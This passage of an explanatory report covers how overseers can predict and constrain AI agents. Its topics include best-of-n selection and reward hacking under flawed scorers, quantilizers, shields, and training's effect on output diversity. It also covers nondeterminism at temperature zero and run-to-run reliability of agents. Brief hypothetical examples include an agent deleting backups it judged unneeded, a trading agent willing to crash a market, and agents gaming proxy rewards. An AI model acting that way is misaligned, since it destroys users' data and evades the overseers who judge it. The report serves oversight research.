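A rejection filter is the limiting case in which every passing output earns a reward of zero and every failing output earns minus infinity, which makes the exponential weight either one or zero. Training and filtering therefore both reweight the same candidates. Best-of-n comes close to the same optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that draws n from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, this version reaches any given average score with at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the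 optimum.

The two methods still differ for an overseer who wants to rule an action out. With β at 1, a penalty of 5 cuts the odds of an action by a factor of about 150, but the action remains possible. A filter that recognises the action every time removes it completely. Training also only approximates its target, a problem that Korbak and colleagues distinguish from having a target that fails to capture what people want. An overseer who knows the reward and β can calculate only the target.

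*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories. The target is even harder to reach in this case because a trajectory includes replies from tools and web pages. If those replies vary at random, no policy can make the favourable replies to a given action more common.

### When the scorer is wrong about rare candidates

So far we have assumed that the scorer is correct. In practice, it is a proxy for a true score that is difficult or impossible to compute, and the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the scorer overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

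Experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023 showed that quality rises at first and then falls as n, the number of candidates, increases. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a KL penalty did not solve this problem. At the same divergence from the original model, the penalty produced more proxy reward but no more true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the average true score under best-of-n changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The average proxy score rises in all four cases, so an overseer who sees only proxy scores cannot tell which case applies.

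In a controlled experiment, researchers generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They treated the proxy score as correct except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, it reduced the true reward from best-of-n, which keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score. Soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher proxy scores, earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50.

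A scorer that is wrong only about the 5% of responses it rates highest is right about 95% of responses. But when it selects the highest-rated of 50 candidates, the chance that at least one falls in that 5% is 92%, so it would be wrong about 92% of its selections. An overseer who knew only its average accuracy would expect it to be right about most of them.

The same researchers also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true ones. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout, and the best choice was not to select. Their method for finding the best n requires true scores, and therefore reliable judgements, for at least some outputs.

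Let ε be the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary samples. Best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by at most n, so it also multiplies the mean squared error by at most n, and the typical error on the selected output can be as large as ε√n. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with an error of 0.05 on ordinary samples could be off by 0.5 at n = 100. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived an upper limit on the loss that contains this term and constructed cases in which the loss grows at about this rate. They add that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

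Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on questions with known answers. They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and selected among them with a reward model. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. To compute the penalty, they trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. This network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so a large error marks an answer as unusual.

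The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BBH-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
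| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, when the reward model alone chose among 512 answers, almost none of its choices were correct. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked better on both MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K answers. The language model and the reward models were small, so the drops may differ in size in the systems that companies now deploy. In those systems too, a large n gives rare candidates many chances to be picked, and ordinary samples contain little evidence about how the scorer will rate those candidates.

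*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges selected outputs by how often they win a pairwise comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to this failure under that measure, but the paper gives a modified version that provably avoids it.

### Limiting how much selection can do

A designer can limit how far the scorer may change the distribution instead of improving the scorer. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule, which she called a "quantilizer". Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. If such an agent searches for the most profitable plan, it may find one that nobody would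 approve.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by expected profit and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so a q of 0.1 means the best tenth. This is the same as a rejection filter with a pass rate of q.

The guarantee follows in one step. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

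expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the original distribution

If human traders cause a crash once in 100,000 trades, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes one at most once in 10,000 trades. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or how it relates to profit. Full maximisation has no such guarantee, because it can always choose an action that a human trader would take once in a billion trades.

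According to the online post *explained simply quantilizers*, no rule can do better than quantilizing if all the designer knows about the cost is that it is low on average under the original distribution. The post calls taking the best of N samples simpler and almost as good. This fits the n-fold ceiling on best-of-n, which corresponds to q = 1/n.

The guarantee is weak when the original distribution already makes a harmful action likely. The three-action agent deletes files 9% of the time before any selection, so with q at 0.1 the guarantee only caps that probability at 90%. The guarantee also weakens quickly over many steps. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with q at 0.1, the probability of a particular path can grow by a factor of up to 10²⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. To keep the factor at 10 for the whole task, the designer would have to quantilize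 over complete plans or complete simulated runs.

Huang and colleagues designed a selection method that similarly limits how much a very high score can raise a candidate's probability. A candidate's weight is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly above it, whereas under the KL-regularised optimum the weight grows exponentially with the score. They proved that the method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. In their GSM8K experiments, its accuracy stayed roughly level where best-of-n's accuracy fell.

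### Shields

Quantilizers limit how often an action is taken, but some tasks require an overseer to rule an action out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a filter that does this, called a shield. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to such a state.

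The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. A filter that checked only the present state might allow the valve to open at 94 litres, since that breaks no rule at that moment. But the tank could gain six litres before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

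A designer can put the shield before the agent, so that the agent chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the shield must stay in place after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always corrects them.

The proof of safety does not depend on how the agent learned or what it prefers. An overseer who cannot predict when the shielded agent will open the valve can therefore still be sure that the agent will not overflow the tank, but only if the abstraction describes the tank accurately. If a faulty pipe let in three litres per second, the shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

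The game for the water tank has only 602 states. A language model agent with a command line and web access can affect far more than any such game could include, so a shield is more realistic for a narrow part of the agent's work, such as a payment system with fixed rules.

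## Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model does

A filter can select only from the candidates a model generates, and reinforcement learning changes those candidates. If training concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, an overseer who has watched the model for a while should be able to predict it better. Researchers have tested for this narrowing by comparing models before and after training.

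### Training on human preferences

Chatbot developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured how much the summaries differed. For wording, they counted distinct sequences of one to five words. For meaning, they used a network to turn texts into vectors and calculated how far apart the vectors were. For logic, they used another network to judge how often sentences from different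 summaries contradicted or implied one another.

Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. There was no meaningful difference in how much they varied in logic. An overseer could therefore better predict how a model trained with RLHF would phrase a summary, but the results are no evidence that its claims had become more consistent.

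Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how much these summaries varied. RLHF reduced this variety too, though by much less, which suggests that the model drifted towards one style whatever the input. Picking the best of 16 summaries with a reward model caused no such drop in variety of wording or meaning, so using a reward model cannot fully explain RLHF's effect.

In the experiment, a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of summaries of the same post. In theory, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, but training missed its theoretical optimum in practice. An overseer therefore cannot infer how varied a model's outputs are from the strength of the penalty.

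However, the same researchers saw no meaningful differences when they tried their measures on models that follow general instructions. They suspect that the measures, designed for short texts, work badly on long answers. RLHF also helped with outcome prediction, since GPT-4 judged that the RLHF models did better than the supervised ones on unfamiliar inputs.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

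### Entropy during reasoning training

Developers now also train models on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), can cause entropy collapse, in which the model's probabilities concentrate on very few tokens.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this collapse in every run without measures to prevent it. According to a summary on the blog leonericsson (2025), the experiments used 11 open models from four families and three training algorithms, with no KL penalty. Within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual improvement. The speed of the fall is informative, although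 some fall is expected without a penalty.

Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relation between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each case. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. For a model that starts at 0.3 nats per token, the formula predicts 76% of the possible gain by the time entropy has fallen by 73%, in line with the averages above. Someone who fits the curve early in training can use it to estimate how well the model will eventually perform, but not which solutions it will settle on.

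When an output scores better than the model's average, training raises its probability. This narrows the distribution if the output was already common and widens it if the output was rare. Common outputs usually scored better in these runs, so entropy kept falling.

The agent that can read a file, search the web or delete a file illustrates both cases under the training rule from the first section. If it earns a reward of 1 for reading, which it already does 67% of the time, one update lowers its entropy from 1.20 to 0.97 bits. If it earns the same reward for deleting, its rarest action, one update raises its entropy to 1.54 bits, because deletion becomes more common but does not yet dominate. Further updates toward deletion lower entropy again, and the agent ends up deleting files almost every time. A temporary rise in entropy during training may therefore mean that the agent has found a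 rare action that earns a reward.

Whether entropy collapses depends on how developers train the model. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the training software's documentation, they report that one of these methods, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times higher than the standard algorithm did after entropy under that algorithm had levelled off. Average scores on seven maths tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. The developers wanted more exploration, and the policy that gave them better results was also harder to predict token by token.

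*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy: the limit on how far one update may change a token's probability, the use of outputs from an earlier version of the model, and the diversity of the training problems. It also links stronger entropy collapse to worse calibration (a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy). An overseer should therefore not take a high probability as evidence that an answer is right. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

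*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes agents, proves that the update limits in some common algorithms implicitly preserve entropy. With only numerical errors fixed, its trained agents completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, a test that uses simulated everyday apps. Methods designed to preserve entropy also left models easier to train on further tasks. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep a policy from becoming too narrow, and overseers should not count on training to make every new model more predictable.

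### Whether training removes possible answers

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures which problems a model can solve, something entropy does not show. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 10% of attempts to 60%, but lowers its rate on problem B from 1% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 72% chance of solving B, for an average of 86%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

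Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained by RLVR on maths problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. For programming and problems with images, training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, so they used that model for comparison. All models answered at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

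The trained models scored higher than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts steadily fell. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

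One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts will guess some answers correctly. This is a real concern in maths, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

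The trained models' lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. An overseer who raises the temperature will therefore not recover everything the original model might have done. Adding a small KL penalty left the one-attempt score about the same and made the score with 128 attempts much lower.

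The paper's stronger claim is that RLVR adds no new reasoning, because the base model can already produce the trained model's solutions. Part of the evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but this was checked on only two problems, with 16 answers each. The training runs were also modest by large developers' standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could overtake the base model. They suggest that agents that interact with an environment over many turns might learn something new, because they gain experience that the original model lacks. Unlike RLVR, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what it could solve.

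If the claim holds for a given system, an overseer can learn something about a trained model before training starts, by sampling the base model and looking for behaviour that the reward would favour. But training uses far more samples than a person can read. In the researchers' comparison of algorithms, each batch contained 1,024 answers. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples would turn up about once every ten batches, and training could then make it common. An overseer who read 1,000 samples beforehand would have about a 10% chance of seeing it.

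*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of diversity as a form of overtraining, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines how far a prompt can still steer a model away from its default perspective. The before-and-after numbers above all come from open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so they are better evidence that narrowing can happen than of how much it happens in those systems.

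### Similar answers from different models

An overseer may also want to know whether experience with one model carries over to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real use, such as requests for ideas, that have many reasonable answers. They found that individual models repeated themselves and, more strikingly, that different models gave very similar answers. The news site The Decoder reports that models from different companies sometimes used identical phrasing.

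Someone who has seen several models answer a brainstorming request can therefore make a fair guess about what another model will write. But the study does not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that this training caused their answers to be similar. Overlapping training data may also contribute.

Having one model check another is less useful when the two are similar, because models that tend to give the same answers may also miss the same problems. Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each example. Reward models and language models used as judges matched human ratings less well on answers where people's preferences differed. Using these models for training or filtering could favour one taste over others that are just as common.

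### Training an agent to be predictable

In the experiments so far, narrowing was a side effect. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, made predictability part of the training objective for simulated robots and cars. They measured it by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty that each step adds to an agent's trajectory:

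h(π) = limit of (1/T) · H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) as T grows

Here π is the policy, X₀ to X_T are the states the agent passes through, and H is the entropy of the whole path. If an agent spends half its time in states with two equally likely successors and the other half in states with only one, its entropy rate is 0.5 bits per step. An agent that always follows the same path has a rate of zero.

When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the entropy rate equals the long-run average of a local entropy:

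l(x) = −Σ_y P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y)

where P_π(x, y) is the probability of moving from state x to state y under the policy. Reinforcement learning can handle averages like this, but it needs a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Local entropy depends on the whole policy, which changes throughout training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replaced it with a surrogate:

s(x, u) = −Σ_y P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y)

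where P(x, u, y) is the probability of reaching y after action u in state x. The surrogate measures the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen its action.

The average surrogate is never higher than the true entropy rate, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy. The researchers proved that some deterministic policy has the lowest average surrogate. Because that policy's true rate equals its surrogate, no other policy has a lower true rate. One can therefore find the most predictable policy by minimising the surrogate, without computing the true rate.

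But the surrogate ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. If every action has only one possible result, the surrogate is zero for every policy, even one that picks actions at random. It would give a language model agent working in an unchanging file system no incentive to sample less randomly.

The full objective is the usual discounted reward minus k times the surrogate rate, where k sets the weight of predictability. The agent has no access to the true transition probabilities, so it trains a second network to predict the next state and estimates entropy from the size of that network's errors. The table shows how much reward is lost for three simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Each figure is an average over ten separately trained agents with 50 runs each, and the agents took their average action instead of sampling one. The last column is calculated from the change in the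 estimated entropy rate.

| Robot | Reward with ordinary training | Change in reward at k = 0.05 | Change in reward at k = 0.5 | Reduction in typical squared prediction error at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 3,145 | +9% | −61% | 15-fold |
| Ant (four legs) | 3,014 | +6% | −60% | about 1,000-fold |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 5,192 | −1% | −14% | 6-fold |

Rewards varied widely between runs, so the small gains at k = 0.05 may be due to chance, but the losses for Walker and Ant at k = 0.5 are much larger. Ant's runs became longer as its reward fell, which suggests it became predictable partly by moving less.

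How much reward is lost for predictability also depends on the training algorithm. With a different one, HalfCheetah earned about 11,100 at k = 1, slightly more than the 10,800 it earned with DDPG, a standard method. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raising k from 0.5 to 1 cut the average reward from 2,645 to 1,557. DDPG always produces a deterministic policy, yet for Ant and HalfCheetah its trajectories had the highest entropy rates of all the methods compared. Removing randomness from an agent's choices is therefore not enough to make its path easy to predict.

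On a simulated highway, training for predictability at k = 1 raised the total reward from 18.9 to 20.9. The cars slowed down and stopped overtaking, so their drives lasted longer, but they received less reward per step because the designers rewarded speed. In a grid world with moving obstacles, agents could flip a switch that stopped the obstacles, for a penalty of 5% of the reward for reaching the goal. Ordinary agents tended to steer around the obstacles, while agents trained for predictability consistently switched them off. This was harmless in the grid world, but people also move unpredictably, and a designer would not want an agent to reduce its entropy rate by restricting people.

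### Narrow policies and unforeseen strategies

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also trained cars to drive through a roundabout, where most of the uncertainty came from the roundabout itself. The agents with a high weight on predictability drove at a constant high speed to get through it as quickly as possible. Someone who knew only that the training rewarded predictability, and that the same method had produced slow driving on the highway, would probably have expected cautious driving, but after watching a few of these drives they could have predicted the next one.

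Entropy cannot distinguish these two results, because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions have them. An agent that reads a file 99.9% of the time has the same entropy as one that deletes a file 99.9% of the time, if the remaining probability is split in the same way. An overseer who has observed either agent can predict its exact action well, but one who has only read the reward function may not know which agent training will produce.

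Observing a model helps an overseer predict its actions only in situations like those observed. A language model can have almost no entropy on the maths problems it trained on but several plausible options when a tool returns an unfamiliar error. It can also have equally low entropy in the new situation but most often choose a different action. Similarly, the consistent record of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI did not settle what it would prescribe alongside a second drug. An overseer would have to run the agent under the new conditions to find out what it does, several times if it samples its outputs.

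## How much the same agent varies on the same task

The number of trial runs an overseer needs depends on how much the agent's behavior varies on the same task. Researchers measure this variation by giving one system the same input many times. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation by making the decoder always pick the most likely token, but outputs often still differ.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

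Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding makes the total depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

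A language model computes its token scores from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can shift the scores slightly. Under greedy decoding, this shift can change which token the model writes only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. If it does, everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different context.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation among engineers for this, which is that graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many calculations at once and may add up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab argues that this is not the main cause, because the calculations that produce a language model's output don't need to add numbers this way. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs.

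Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and as "New York City" in the other eight.

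The lab then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the chip's calculations, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new kernels were slower: in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running language models, adopted the method.

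The new kernels remove the effect of server load, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can still change a model's responses significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. An overseer who predicts an agent by running a copy should therefore match its hardware and software as well as its weights.

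Rounding can also affect which policy a developer ends up with. During reinforcement learning, one program often generates the outputs and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs, the reward collapsed partway through without a correction for this difference. Training went smoothly with a correction, or when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities.

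### How one token can redirect an answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for points in a model's response where a different token could have led to a different final answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one response to a question. At each token of that response, they listed the alternatives that had at least a 5% chance. For each alternative, they had the model continue from it 30 times and recorded the final answers. They used these to estimate how the probability of each final answer changed from token to token.

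One question required the model to identify an actress from several facts. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer among continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token, the model began to state a false date of birth for another actress, Mia Sara, and from then on almost every continuation gave her as the answer. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so someone who checked only the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

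Some forks occurred where a reader would not look for them. In one maths problem, the likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

The researchers tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used a statistical model to detect sudden changes. They found at least one sudden change in 63% of the questions that asked for the last letters of several names, 43% of those from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and 27% of those from GSM8K, but in none of the questions about coin flips. GPT-3.5 is much less capable than current models, so these percentages may not apply to them.

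The risk of a fork grows with the length of an answer. If each token has a 1% chance of sending the answer in a very different direction, an answer of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of avoiding every fork. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this chance, which they call the survival rate, and found averages between 13% and 33% for the seven tasks. The equation printed in their paper multiplies the risks of a fork at each token, which would make survival rise as the text gets longer. The standard formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each fork, and it matches the falling curves they report.

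A transcript records only one of the many ways an agent's run could have gone. Suppose an agent writes that nobody needs some backups, then deletes them. An overseer can't tell from the transcript whether the agent would do this in 3% of runs or 90%. The overseer can estimate the rate by rerunning the task many times from the beginning, and can then rerun it many times from just after that sentence. If the agent deletes the backups in 3 of 100 full runs but in 90 of 100 continuations, the risk depends largely on whether it writes that sentence or something like it. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies this kind of resampling to sentences in a model's reasoning and argues that interpreting the reasoning requires it.

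Resampling at this level of detail takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens to analyse each answer, and those answers were much shorter than most agents' trajectories. Resampling from a single point takes less. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this with AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations in which a language model plays the doctor. The researchers stopped each consultation just before the final diagnosis and had the model write that last step ten times. The consultation up to that point usually determined whether the diagnosis was correct. An overseer who waits until late in a task can therefore make a better forecast, but has less time to act on it.

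### Steady scores and changing results

Agents have more opportunities to diverge than chatbots, because each action changes what they see next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check the agent's solution. It ran every combination of three open models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings ten times on each problem, for 60,000 trajectories in total.

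The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in scores between runs, and sometimes increased it. It could also make an agent much less capable. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

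An agent's overall score may vary by only a few percentage points between runs even when its results on individual problems vary a lot. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its score would typically vary by only about 2.2 percentage points from run to run, yet nobody could predict which problems it would solve next time.

Several smaller experiments also found that average scores changed little between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system at temperature zero on 1,540 questions, in which the best and worst scores differed by 13 questions. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three identical runs of an agent on planning and optimisation tasks produced similar pass rates, and the hard tasks remained hard in every run.

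*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran two agents three times on each of 80 artificial worlds, with different random noise in the data each time. The share of worlds each agent solved changed little, but results on individual worlds sometimes differed. The intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the results on the same world are, was 0.66 for one agent and 0.69 for the other, where 1 would mean that the three attempts always agreed. For an agent that solves half of the worlds, 0.66 means that two attempts at the same world have different results about 17% of the time.

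Two measures help to distinguish an agent that can do a task from one that does it every time. As before, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so the agent succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time, although it almost never fails all eight. But an agent can also have an average success rate of 90% because it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its pass^8 is then 90%, and an overseer who has tested it on each task knows exactly which one to keep away from it.

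Researchers can estimate pass^k from more than k runs. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimate for that task is the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(m, k). With nine successes in ten runs, half of the possible groups of five contain the failed run, so the pass^5 estimate is 50%. The pass@5 estimate is 100% because every group of five contains at least one success.

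The table gives results for two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column, pass@5 minus pass^5, is the share of problems that the agent solved in some but not all of its five attempts.

| Agent | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
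| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

DeepSWE-preview succeeds five times in a row on 15.5% of the problems. If it had its average 34.4% chance of success on every problem, it would do so on only 0.5%. An overseer who has seen the agent attempt a problem several times can therefore forecast the next result much better than from the average alone. On more than a third of the problems, however, the agent succeeds on some of the five attempts and fails on others.

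Newer models are also inconsistent by this measure. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of routine business tasks. Toloka sells data to AI developers and published the result on its own blog, so the figure deserves some caution.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The broadest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero where possible. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their default settings.

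The researchers used two sets of tasks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. The study used only the 165 questions in its validation set. In tau-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests, such as changing a booking, and a program checks whether the database is correct at the end. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

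Some of the variation comes from outside the model under test, even at temperature zero. Web pages can change between runs, and the simulated customers in tau-bench may reply differently. The results therefore don't measure the model in isolation, but an overseer of a deployed agent faces the same sources of variation.

The study's first measure, outcome consistency, describes how often repeated runs of a task have the same result. The version released in February 2026 had an error in the formula. It was meant to divide the variance among a task's five runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtract the ratio from one. But the researchers applied a small-sample correction, which multiplies the variance of five runs by 5/4. Every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Tasks with five identical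 results scored one, so the average score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

After four readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers replaced the formula with

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The table shows how the two versions score a task.

| Successes in five runs | February version | Corrected version | Chance that two of the runs differ |
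|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 40% |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 60% |

The blog post that accompanied the February version gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Because of the error, these numbers are not comparable with the corrected scores, but they are still informative as the share of tasks with five identical results.

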